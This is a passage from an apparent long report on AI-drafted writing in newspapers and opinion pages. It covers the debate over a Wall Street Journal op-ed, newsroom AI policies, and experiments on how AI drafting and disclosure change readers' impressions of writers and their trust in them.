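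Paul Gigot, who edits the Wall Street Journal's opinion pages, defended Druckenmiller. In a statement he called AI "a fact of modern life" and said the paper asks "whether what we publish from contributors reflects an author's original argument", and whether the author has the standing and credibility to make it. He also said that the Journal had known Druckenmiller for years and that nobody could doubt the opinion was genuine. The paper had published the article without disclosing any AI use, and it added no disclosure after Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI (Nover, 2026, *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*).

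Gigot expanded on this in a column that Roush (2026) quotes at length in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*. He wrote that his own staff may not let AI draft a column or an editorial, because readers need to know that the writers aren't "subcontracting" their ideas or prose to a machine. Outside contributors, he argued, aren't professional writers, and many politicians and chief executives already use speechwriters or hired firms. He asked how different that was from using AI to streamline an essay, and he suspected that Druckenmiller's staff had helped with Druckenmiller's earlier articles.

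He also doubted that disclosure would work. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, he wondered whether editors would have to question every contributor about exactly how they had used a chatbot. He thought Druckenmiller's real offence was admitting what others hide.

Gigot's defence fits the distinction between author and drafter well, provided that Druckenmiller decided what the article claimed. The reaction of his main audience, people in finance, also supports it. According to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026), they paid more attention to his attack on Bessent than to the style. They wanted to know what a famous investor thought of the Treasury's policy, and the article gave them his view.

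The calculator is a poor comparison. CJR's *Slippery Slop* (2026) points out that a calculator performs a discrete task but can't build a financial model or choose its assumptions. A language model can supply the assumptions, examples and conclusion as well as the prose. Druckenmiller's remark that he turned down many suggestions counts in his favour, because it shows he was making choices. But it also shows that the model offered him more than arithmetic, and he doesn't say how much of the argument he had before he started.

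Gigot judged the opinion genuine because his paper had long known Druckenmiller, who also had a public record on markets and deficits. An editor has neither kind of evidence for a nurse in Ohio who sends in her first op-ed about hospital staffing, so the test works best for people who are already famous. That is awkward for the op-ed page, which The New York Times first created to give a voice to various members of the community, according to Kennedy, who cites the media historian Michael Socolow.

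Critics wanted different things from the Journal. The investor Jason Calacanis thought the disclosure belonged in the first sentence, and that an opinion its owner couldn't be bothered to write wasn't worth publishing. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, wanted disclosure but also objected to using AI for an entire piece. Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcast host, cared only whether the writing was good, since underlings had been writing op-eds for prominent people for years without much fuss. LoGiurato (2026) reported in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* that some Journal newsroom staff and their union worried about the precedent. The newsroom and the opinion pages follow separate standards, but readers who lose trust in one may also lose trust in the other.

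### What other papers allow

Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers whether they would do the same. None of those who replied said they would. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises their answers. The Chicago Tribune's editor wanted "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans". Others allowed some help from AI but not generated text. The table compares their rules with those Semafor collected, the Journal's, and the practice of Cleveland.com, which uses AI to draft news.

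| Whose work | What AI may do | Notice to readers |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times guest essays | Nothing in developing or drafting the essay | No AI text to disclose |
| Washington Post guest articles | Nothing; writers must confirm that they used neither AI nor editing software | No AI text to disclose |
| USA Today opinion submissions | Basic spelling and grammar checks | No AI text to disclose |
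| Los Angeles Times outside submissions | Research and reporting, but no generated text | No AI text to disclose |
| Wall Street Journal opinion staff | No drafting | No AI text to disclose |
| Wall Street Journal outside contributors | Drafting, if the argument is the contributor's own | None on the Druckenmiller article |
| Cleveland.com news reports | Drafting from reporters' material | A note under the article |

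Newspapers whose rules leave no AI text to disclose may still publish some. Semafor's check flagged 12 guest articles in the Times and 17 in the Post as at least partly AI. Some of those flags may be wrong, but probably not most. The Denver Post screens letters and columns with a detector, but its editorial pages editor is certain that it has unknowingly published AI-written material. A former Pittsburgh Post-Gazette editor said his two-person team had relied on "gut".

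Asking contributors to sign a statement, as the Post does, makes it clearer afterwards who is at fault, but people sign and use AI anyway. From 2023, applicants in the study by Isley and colleagues had to attest that they had not used generative AI, yet GPTZero rated at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of those who applied in 2025. A newspaper contributor has more to lose than an applicant, because exposure would be public, but also has less reason to expect a check, since small opinion desks have little time for one.

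A strict ban can also penalise better uses of AI. In August 2026, after readers questioned the style of a guest column, the Financial Times added a note saying that AI had condensed a longer draft before the author submitted it, and that the paper's code prohibits AI in the writing process. If that is all that happened, the columnist wrote more than the paper printed and used software to do a copy editor's work. He still broke the code, while a minister who signed a column that an adviser wrote from scratch would have complied with it.

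Newspapers have printed columns like the minister's for decades. Semafor notes that junior staff or outside public relations firms have long drafted op-eds for big names. Helen Jung, the opinion editor at The Oregonian, told Benton that this made it hard to justify banning ordinary contributors from using AI to polish their own writing. She still wouldn't let AI generate the argument or the draft. Her position is better for the nurse from Ohio than either the Times ban or Gigot's test, because the nurse could use the help she can afford, whether or not she is well known. The inconsistency remains, though, because a senator's aide can still come up with the argument and write the draft.

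Politicians' aides may now be using AI too. New York Focus, a local news outlet, ran 43 recent op-eds by New York politicians through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged most of them as containing at least some AI text. If an aide drafts an op-ed with a model and a politician signs it, that breaks any rule that only humans may craft opinions, but readers who assumed the politician wrote it would have been wrong even if the aide hadn't used AI.

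Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers publish a list of which AI uses need no disclosure (such as grammar checks), which need it (such as heavy rewriting) and which the paper won't accept (such as generating a full article). Such a list would be an improvement for the 91 newspapers in their sample that had no public AI policy. European law wouldn't require papers to go further, because the AI Act exempts text that someone has properly reviewed. However, 24 of 34 readers in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) wanted governments to regulate AI disclosure in news.

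### Newsrooms where AI drafts the news

Some editors use AI drafting openly. In October 2025 Chris Quinn, who edits Cleveland.com and its newspaper, The Plain Dealer, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist". CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) explains the job. Reporters gather the information, and the specialist has a chatbot turn it into an article, then checks the facts. Quinn hoped reporters would spend more time reporting and less time writing. He filled the post in January 2026.

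SEJ's *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn't Human* describes articles that disclose the use of AI in two places. A reporter shares the byline with the "Advance Local Express Desk", and a note at the bottom says that the article was "produced with assistance from AI tools and reviewed by Cleveland.com staff". The byline is the weaker disclosure, because readers are unlikely to guess that an express desk is a chatbot. The note is accurate but vague, because "assistance" could also describe a spelling check. Oregon Live's note under its weather reports is better because it tells readers that generative AI produced a draft from National Weather Service information, so anyone who doubts the forecast knows where to check.

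The Media Copilot, the website that summarised Nieman Lab's findings, goes further. It credits the article to "The Copilot", which it describes as a generative AI writer, and names Romy Abu-Fadel as editor. Readers can see what drafted the text and who checked it. It is less clear who decided what the article would report, though this hardly matters for a summary of somebody else's work.

When stories are produced quickly, there is reason to ask how thoroughly they are checked. Landymore reports in *Trickle Down Slop-onomics* that an editor at Fortune used AI to produce 600 stories in six months, more than his colleagues write in a year. That is between four and five every working day. He might still check each one properly if they are short and based on a single document, such as a company's results. The editor-in-chief of The Wall Street Journal sent a Fortune editor an email congratulating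 the magazine on embracing AI, and had her own staff read about how it does so.

When Russell and colleagues formally published their study in July 2026, they added a factual check, which found that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written ones to contain hallucinated claims, meaning details the model made up. Hardly any of the flagged articles disclosed AI use, so the result mostly describes undisclosed drafting in papers with no public policy. It may be unfair to a newsroom that employs someone to catch such errors, but it does show that many papers aren't catching them.

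### What a byline promises

With a byline, a newspaper mainly promises that the named person did the reporting and will answer for the facts. Newspapers have never promised that reporters choose every word. Correspondents used to dictate notes over the telephone to a rewrite desk, which is where Quinn's specialist gets his title, and editors have always changed copy. On this understanding, a newspaper can still keep its promise when AI drafts an article from a reporter's notes. Russell and colleagues found that 76% of the flagged articles with a long quotation had at least one that Pangram judged human, which is some evidence of real reporting behind AI text.

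Drafting a news report involves decisions about substance. A chatbot drafting a report on a three-hour council meeting might open with parking charges and leave the treasurer's resignation for the ninth paragraph. A fact-checker could approve every sentence, yet the reporter who attended would know that the story was wrong. A specialist should check the facts, but if the article will carry the reporter's name, the reporter should also read the draft and be able to change it.

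Journalists sometimes object to AI features that appear alongside their stories. *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines for 14 days over journalistic integrity concerns* (Editor and Publisher, October 2026) reported on a protest at the Akron Beacon Journal and a sister paper. The publisher had added an AI chatbot to the papers' websites. Unionised staff demanded that the publisher remove their names from stories that featured the chatbot, although the chatbot hadn't written them. The staff evidently thought that readers would take a byline as vouching for the chatbot's answers too.

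Readers expect different things from an opinion byline depending on who signs it, as with the essayist on grief and the bank president. Gigot mentions the pleasure of following one staff columnist's idiosyncratic style, whereas Druckenmiller's readers came for his judgement. An advice column is closer to the staff columnist's case, because a reader who writes in about a family quarrel presumably wants a person to have thought about it. Russell and colleagues found AI-generated replies in a popular advice column.

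Gigot's separate rules for staff and guests therefore make sense, but his readers see both kinds of byline on the same page with nothing to tell them apart. An editor could fix that by asking each guest one question, who or what drafted the article and from what material, and printing the answer when it isn't simply the author. "An AI model drafted this article from the author's notes" is shorter than the usual line about the author's job. The question would also reveal which articles were drafted by speechwriters and public relations firms, so papers may be reluctant to ask it.

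Neither the question nor the byline would cover words that come from someone else. Russell and colleagues describe a local news article that Pangram rated human-written except for a quotation about shade and greenery on school campuses, which it flagged as AI. The reporter had probably received the quotation in a prepared statement and had no reason to suspect that AI wrote it. Readers usually assume that somebody said quoted words aloud, but press offices were writing quotations for officials long before they had chatbots.

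## What readers infer about a writer when AI drafting is not disclosed

Readers who aren't told about AI drafting guess from the wording how sure, angry and well educated the person who signed the text is. Bormann objected to ghostwriting in 1961 because he thought it let voters admire qualities that the candidate doesn't have. Experiments have now measured how AI drafting changes readers' guesses.

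Experiments on what readers infer from undisclosed AI drafting have to be blind, meaning readers don't know AI is involved. If researchers announce that AI drafted a paragraph, the ratings reflect both the wording and readers' opinions of people who use AI. Without the announcement, a systematic difference between the ratings of two sets of paragraphs has to come from the paragraphs. Blind experiments can't predict how people will react to a disclosure, but they match the usual situation, in which nobody discloses.

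### Two paragraphs from each writer

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in Britain. The main one had 1,501 adults as writers and 10,017 others as readers. Each writer got three political propositions from a pool of 100, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. Writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph.

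Writers had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it in only 23% of cases, and usually very little. When asked which version they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, they chose the AI's in 63% of cases. They had already written their own, so they weren't choosing the AI's to save effort. In about half of the cases where they chose the AI's version, they said that it reflected their opinion better.

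Each reader then rated ten paragraphs on 29 points without being told anything about AI. The main comparison leaves out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, because those writers would probably not have published the AI's. Each remaining AI paragraph had its supposed author's approval. Readers' ratings differed on all 29 points, and the table gives some of the average changes.

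| What readers rated | Change with the AI version, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| How informative the paragraph was | +23.4 |
| How clear it was | +9.5 |
| How optimistic the writer seemed | +9.6 |
| How confident the writer seemed | +7.8 |
| How extreme the writer's opinion seemed | +4.5 |
| How friendly the writer seemed | +4.5 |
| How angry the writer seemed | −3.7 |
| How open the writer seemed to changing their mind | −0.8 |

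Most of these changes are modest, and a good editor might also have made the paragraphs clearer. The writers' apparent backgrounds changed much more. The odds that a reader would place the writer above any given level of education were 5.3 times as high for the AI version. If half of readers guessed from a woman's own paragraph that she had been to university, about 84% would guess so from the AI version. Readers of the AI versions also thought the writers earned more and were more likely to be native English speakers.

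AI drafting also made writers look more alike. It raised apparent confidence by about 18 points for people whose own paragraphs sounded very unsure, but by fewer than 3 points for people who already sounded very confident. Someone reading letters to an editor would find it harder to tell a firm conviction from a tentative one.

Röttger and colleagues had writers answer some of the same questions about themselves that readers answered about them, and found that the AI versions made readers' impressions less accurate. The AI versions could have made those impressions more accurate, since people who write badly may seem less thoughtful than they are. Self-reports are imperfect evidence of what someone is like, but they are a reasonable guide to how strongly a person holds an opinion.

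Röttger and colleagues collected the main data in June and July 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. All three models changed readers' ratings by nearly the same amounts and mostly in the same directions. The researchers suspect this is because companies train models to produce text that human raters like. Newer models may behave differently, but they will have the same weakness if raters still prefer confident, upbeat prose.

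Readers got almost as distorted a picture of writers who gave the model their own reasons as of writers who gave it only an agreement rating. The average change over 20 of the scales was 10.2 points with the reasons and 10.5 with only the rating. It fell to about 5 or 6 points when the model had a complete paragraph to improve or rewrite.

### Trust and persuasion

In June 2026 Röttger and colleagues tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. They gave 802 new readers 20p in each of four rounds of a trust game. A reader could keep the money or send some of it to a paragraph's author. The researchers told readers that the amount sent would triple and that the author would then choose how much to return. Readers sent about 1.6p more when the paragraph was an AI version.

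This advantage was larger when the AI had changed the writer's image more. AI versions earned their authors only 0.6p extra when earlier readers had rated the two paragraphs in a pair almost alike, and 2.5p extra when those ratings differed most.

Another 7,996 readers gave their views on political propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI versions moved them 1.4 points further towards the writer's position, on a 100-point scale, than the writers' own paragraphs did. This advantage was 2.9 points when the AI had changed the paragraph a lot, but was not significant when it had changed little.

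Röttger and colleagues conclude that AI text gets its advantage from distortion, not from AI assistance itself. Their data suggest a less troubling explanation. The AI changed readers' impressions most when the human paragraph was weak, so the high-distortion group probably contains many poor paragraphs that were easy to improve. The trust game cannot show that anyone misplaced their trust, because the researchers paid a fixed return and no writer made any decision. It does show that readers will act on their impression of a writer, at least when only pennies are at stake, so an inaccurate impression matters under the reliance test.

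Some inaccuracies don't wrong the reader, as the immigrants' letters to officials showed. But a political paragraph is supposed to tell readers what its author thinks and how strongly, so it misleads them if it makes a mild supporter of a policy sound like a committed one.

### When AI only polishes

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage. The researchers took six real posts from before 2020 and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3, a small model that ran on their own computer, revise each one under four different instructions. The 214 participants, who used LinkedIn at least monthly, each rated one original post and three altered versions of other posts. The researchers didn't mention AI until later.

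The posts polished without a label scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale and 0.013 higher for transparency, meaning how clearly a post showed what its information was based on. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, so on average the polishing had no detectable effect on either rating.

This fits the British results better than it first seems to. LinkedIn users tend to write competently about their work, and three of the four instructions asked the model only to refine a finished post. In the trust game, too, AI text had little advantage where the model had changed little. Participants in the LinkedIn study also judged fewer traits. They rated whether an author was knowledgeable, considerate and honest, but not how educated or extreme the author seemed, so changes in those impressions could have gone unnoticed. The study used only six posts, without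 authors' names, so it can't settle much about LinkedIn as a whole.

The fourth instruction was to add one idea that the original didn't contain. Participants rated the resulting posts about 0.23 points more trustworthy and about 0.24 points more transparent than posts the same models had only refined. Yet the person who wrote the original had neither thought of the added idea nor checked it. Joos and colleagues rightly want people to treat added content differently from restyling. Readers can't spot the addition, so only the person posting can distinguish the two.

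Participants were also poor at spotting AI when the researchers finally asked them to. They were right 49% of the time, wrong 38% of the time and undecided otherwise. They recognised 67% of the original posts as human but only 43% of the altered ones as AI, which suggests they assumed a person had written a post unless something seemed odd. Telling the model not to sound like AI didn't make its involvement harder to spot. Participants flagged 45% of those posts as AI, compared with 39% of the posts produced by a plain request to refine.

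In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025), 647 Americans imagined receiving an email and described their impression of the sender. Some learned that the sender had written it, some that AI had generated it, and some that they couldn't know which. Others heard nothing about AI, and they formed almost the same impressions as people who knew the sender had written it. Even people reminded that AI might have written the email judged the sender too favourably. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

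Zhu and Molnar's participants knew from their own habits that people use AI to write emails, but they didn't take this into account unless somebody mentioned it. This counts against the defence that everyone now knows how such texts are written.

### What the writer's approval is worth

Readers in the British study formed a less accurate impression of the writers, even though the writers had approved their paragraphs. Röttger and colleagues conclude that human review "offers at best a weak safeguard" against more opinionated political writing. Druckenmiller, however, defended his op-ed by saying that his name was on it and that it was his message. Many people who use AI would say the same, since they read the draft and agreed with it. The EU's exemption for text that a person has reviewed rests on a similar idea.

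The writers cared how they came across. When the researchers asked them how acceptable they would find various changes to their image, with 50 as the midpoint, seeming clearer scored 81 and seeming more politically extreme scored 35. So they accepted paragraphs that changed their image in a way they said they didn't want.

One possible reason is that the writers didn't know this could happen, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 669 new writers and added pop-up warnings. Some warnings said that AI tends to make a person's political opinion seem more extreme, some mentioned benefits such as clarity, and some covered both. None of them reliably changed how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. A general warning doesn't show writers which sentences to change. Writers also have trouble seeing the problem because they read the draft already knowing how strongly they feel,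 while a stranger has only the draft to go by.

Changing the model's behaviour worked better, but had a drawback. In a third experiment, with 769 writers, instructing the model not to distort the writer's position produced no reliable improvement. The researchers then used the earlier readers' ratings to train two systems. One used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem to readers. The other predicted the same for ten AI-written paragraphs. The program offered the writer the AI paragraph with the closest predicted score, with a heavier penalty for paragraphs that seemed too extreme. This re-ranking cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4.

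But the writers preferred the AI's paragraph in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because the more faithful versions also seemed less confident, clear and knowledgeable. People seem to want to sound confident without sounding extreme, but readers tend to perceive the two together. A company that sells writing software has little reason to make its product represent writers more faithfully if customers then like it less.

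The study's conditions may have made approval look weaker than it is. The writers were paid volunteers giving opinions on assigned topics, and nothing they wrote would appear under their names. The results held when the researchers left out topics that a writer knew or cared little about, but a candidate for parliament would probably still edit more carefully. On the other hand, these writers had just put the same opinion in their own words, so they could compare the draft with their own version, which a busy executive who starts from an AI draft can't do.

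The study also had no group working with a human editor or ghostwriter, so it can't show that AI misrepresents people more than a speechwriter does. It shows only that the misrepresentation remains after people approve the text. Its evidence is limited to political opinions in one country, and the same shifts may not occur in a condolence letter or a product review.

### Agreeing with an idea and having it

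To approve a draft, a writer also needs a view to check it against. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about whether social media is good for society. The researchers had set an AI assistant to favour one side and to offer a continuation whenever the writer paused. During the interview, each person watched a replay of their writing and explained what they had been thinking.

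Many writers stopped deciding what to say next and started judging whether they agreed with what the software offered. One person had meant to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another agreed with points they "hadn't actually thought of" while writing. The writers felt in control throughout because they could delete anything they disliked.

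Bhat and colleagues also analysed the records of 1,291 people from an earlier experiment, some of whom had written without AI. Those who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for the suggested text that people had accepted outright. The suggestions had therefore also influenced the words that people typed themselves, where neither an editor nor a detector would look for AI influence.

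AI suggestions can also change the writer's own opinion. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal (an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Some used an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. Afterwards, their attitudes were closer to the assistant's position, and most hadn't noticed its bias. Warning them about the bias beforehand or telling them afterwards made no difference.

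A person who signs such an essay can truthfully say that it contains their opinion. People get opinions from friends, newspapers and editors, and nobody expects them to list these sources. The assistants in both studies were also deliberately biased, and Bhat and colleagues' assistant ran on GPT-3, an old model, so ordinary software may influence writers less. The difficulty is greatest when a reader wants an independent judgement, for example from a referee or an expert witness. If ten witnesses approved drafts from the same model, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it seemed.

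### Whether writers feel that the text is theirs

Someone who feels that a text isn't really theirs might be expected to disclose AI help. Researchers call the feeling that a text is one's own "ownership." Participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) mostly described it as having their own ideas in the text, though some meant having done the writing themselves. This difference explains how someone can think an AI paragraph states their view better than their own did and still not feel that they wrote it.

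In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people produced postcards from New York for a blog. They wrote one themselves, edited one written by an AI, chose one from three AI drafts, and used one exactly as the AI wrote it. They felt that all the AI-drafted postcards belonged mainly to the AI, including the one they had edited. But when they filled in the author's name, no more than seven of the 30 mentioned AI on any of them. One participant thought this was fine "as long as the person using the AI reviews the text". This is the approval defence again, made here by someone with no public reputation to protect.

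Researchers have since found the same loss of ownership with newer tools. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email without help, and a proposal and a cover letter with suggestions from a model. Participants rated their sense of ownership 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale for the assisted pieces. The comparison is imperfect because proposals and cover letters differ from emails in other ways. When the software imitated a sample of the person's earlier writing, ownership recovered by about 0.4 points, and people also took slightly more of their text from the AI.

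That last result makes a feeling of ownership a poor guide to whether a writer should disclose. People who had contributed a little less felt more like owners, apparently because the words sounded like them. The evidence on personalisation is mixed. Draxler and colleagues found that it made no difference to ownership. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the AI drew on passages that participants had highlighted. Personalisation lowered their sense of ownership, and they edited less.

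Whether the writer or the AI drafts first seems to matter more than the style. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of people writing supportive messages for an online mental health forum, one participant felt most secure when they wrote a reply first and had the AI strengthen it. Two others felt that they were just cleaning up the AI's text, and one of them wished the AI had edited theirs instead. Readers also have a reason to prefer that the writer draft first, because in the British experiment the model changed readers' impression of the writer about half as much when it started from a full paragraph.

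In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) collected 52 complete accounts in which people, mostly educated and enthusiastic AI users, described one task that felt like their own and one that didn't. People felt the work was theirs when they had led it, challenged the drafts or rewritten them, even if they couldn't have finished the project alone. They didn't feel this when they had only approved the result. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". The same description would fit many of the British writers who left the AI's paragraph unchanged.

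Yet ownership didn't determine who was willing to disclose their AI use. Some of Wei and colleagues' respondents were proud of their work but kept quiet because of the stigma, while others readily disclosed because they didn't want credit for text they hadn't produced. Several would rather explain how they had used AI than use a bare label, which they feared would obscure their own contribution.

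Whether writers credit AI may depend as much on how they are asked as on how they feel. For a second experiment, Draxler and colleagues replaced the blank author field with a menu that included "AI", and 71 of 96 people selected it or named the model. The menu may not be the only reason, because the two experiments also differed in other ways, such as everyone in the second receiving a finished text. But a newspaper could easily add a similar menu to its submission form for contributors.

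## Experiments on trust in people who disclose AI use

Some people told Wei and colleagues that they had not disclosed using AI in their work because they feared stigma. Experiments suggest that this fear is realistic. People usually trust someone less after that person discloses using AI, a loss called the disclosure penalty. But if someone else reveals the AI use later, trust tends to fall more than if the person had disclosed it.

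### The disclosure penalty

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported thirteen experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). Participants judged professors, supervisors, subordinates, analysts, creative workers and investment funds. In every experiment, they trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't. Ober (2025) gives some of the effect sizes in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

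Schilke and Reimann report a total of more than 5,000 participants in their own article about the research, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025). Dibia's later paper on book reviews, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), gives the total as more than 3,000. Either number is large for this kind of research.

In the simplest design, used in the grading experiment, participants consider a familiar job, are or aren't told that the person doing it used AI, and rate how much they trust that person. In a second design, participants read the message itself. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and gave them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a co-worker. A randomly chosen group saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the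 others saw only a loading wheel. Everyone then rated the director, for example on whether they would give him a task that was critical to them if they couldn't monitor him.

Average trust was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, about 15% lower. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw no disclosure trusted the director more than about two thirds of those who saw one. Both groups read the same letter, so its wording can't explain the gap. But many people would expect a manager to write a dismissal personally, and disclosing AI use in a stock report might have lowered trust in him less. The participants also knew nothing else about him, and Schilke and Reimann point out that the result may not carry over to established relationships, in which people have other evidence.

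Ober reports that trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed the output. A note like Cleveland.com's, which says that staff reviewed the article, may therefore still reduce trust in a newspaper. Trust fell less among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did fall.

People who disclosed AI use were still trusted less when disclosure was compulsory. Since they had no choice about disclosing, this suggests that readers react more to the AI use than to the decision to mention it. This is a problem for lawmakers and editors, because a disclosure rule that is easy to break will penalise those who obey it. Schilke and Reimann recommend that anyone who mandates disclosure also enforce it strictly and present AI use as a normal part of the job.

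### Why trust falls

Schilke and Reimann attribute the lower trust in people who disclose AI use to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that their conduct seems less proper for the setting. People take for granted that a manager or teacher does the thinking personally, and disclosure draws attention to a departure from that expectation. In their follow-up, they divide legitimacy into three judgements. *Typicality* is how normal the practice seems, *commitment* is how much effort and care the person seems to put into the job, and *authenticity* is how far the work seems to express the person's own judgement.

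To see whether people have these worries, they asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance, a human resources manager, who says she has started using ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Seventy-six thought this socially inappropriate and explained why in writing. Some said using AI for hiring wasn't common practice. Others complained that she was "taking the easy route" or would fail to see the person behind the application.

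These answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers first defined three kinds of legitimacy for the participants and then asked how she violated each one. People told that one kind concerns "common practice" will naturally write about what is common. The other 54 participants, 42% of the total, had no objection, and the researchers didn't ask them why.

In the warehouse experiment, ratings of typicality, commitment and authenticity fell after the disclosure. The data fit a sequence in which people find the practice unusual, which makes them doubt the director's commitment and authenticity, and so trust him less. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that the evidence for this order is only correlational, since they measured these judgements without manipulating them separately. If the order is right, disclosure should reduce trust less as AI drafting becomes common, because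 fewer people will find it unusual.

Only part of the penalty would then reflect something audiences reasonably rely on. An employee has good reason to care whether the director thought about a dismissal before signing the letter, but not to distrust him just because ChatGPT is an unusual way to write one. The trust ratings combine both reactions, so a 15% penalty doesn't show how much, if at all, the director wronged anybody.

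### How the penalty varies

Raj, Berg and Seamans found the same effect in creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Ratings fell when people believed that AI had written a piece or helped with it, by an average of 6.2% according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. Describing the model as highly capable or giving it a name and a gender did not reliably reduce the penalty, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. The 6.2% isn't directly comparable with the 16 to 20% above, because these participants judged pieces of writing, while Schilke and Reimann's judged people and firms.

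The effect of disclosure also depends on what the AI did. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that disclosure lowered quality ratings for essays and stories, especially if AI had helped to generate new content. The distinction is roughly between using AI to word an author's ideas and using it to supply them.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) compared the same readers' ratings of an author before and after disclosure. The study gave 261 people in Japan four texts each, from a set that included thank-you letters, diary entries, equipment tutorials and science fiction. Participants rated the supposed author, were told that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, saw the relevant sentences highlighted, and rated the author again. The percentage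 was chosen at random from 0 to 100, but GPT-4o had in fact written all of the texts, with light corrections by a person.

Participants rated an author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable the larger the share of the text they attributed to AI. The loss was greatest for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital. On a seven-point scale, people who wrote these lost about a third of a point more trust and about half a point more likability than people who wrote factual texts. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology letter after learning that AI had contributed 10% of it. Others accepted limited help, and two thirds of the comments that called AI use appropriate were about texts with a disclosed AI share below half.

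Many of the reasons participants gave can't have come from the text. In 132 comments, they called the style mechanical or unnatural, although they had read the same sentences minutes earlier and the highlighted ones were no more artificial than the rest. Some who learned that a text was written entirely by a human praised its author's intelligence and sincerity. The loss was smaller among readers who knew more about AI, although Schilke and Reimann found that even frequent users of AI trusted people less after a disclosure. Nakano and colleagues' study doesn't test honesty alone, because the researchers, not the author, revealed the AI's share.

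Visible effort may help where reassuring phrases don't. A 2025 paper by Carney, Riveros and Tully, as summarised by the research platform Prolific, combined TikTok engagement data with six experiments. It found that disclosing AI-generated content reduced engagement, mainly because viewers thought the creators had made less effort and felt less connected to them. Signs of greater effort softened the effect. This fits the idea that readers are worried about commitment, and describing the interviews or calculations behind an AI-drafted report is more convincing than saying it was "reviewed by a human".

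Disclosing AI use does not reduce trust in every experiment. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news writing with 40 participants, trust fell after a detailed disclosure but not after a one-line notice, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect. A public health experiment with 1,500 participants found that early disclosure made the messages less credible but did not change trust in the organisation behind them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that an AI label does not always make a message less persuasive.

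Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. They conclude that resistance depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. On average, people responded worse to AI by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the gap was smaller in studies from 2020 onwards than in those from the decade before. Most of this work concerned algorithms, assistants and robots, so it bears only indirectly on people who disclose using AI. The change over time is still a reason to doubt that percentages measured in 2024 or 2025 will last.

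### When someone else reveals it

The last of Schilke and Reimann's thirteen experiments included cases in which a third party exposed the AI use, for instance after running a detector. Trust fell further than it did after disclosure, perhaps because exposure reveals both that the person used AI and that they hid it.

Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested something similar with a real organisation in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, about topics such as melanoma and strep throat. One group saw no mention of AI, and another saw a statement that the agency hadn't used it. Two groups saw a badge and caption on each post, which labelled it "edited by AI" in one group and "generated by AI" in the other. The last group saw the plain posts and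 then read that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been making such posts with generative AI and had chosen not to disclose it. As far as the researchers knew, the CDC had used no AI for any of the posts.

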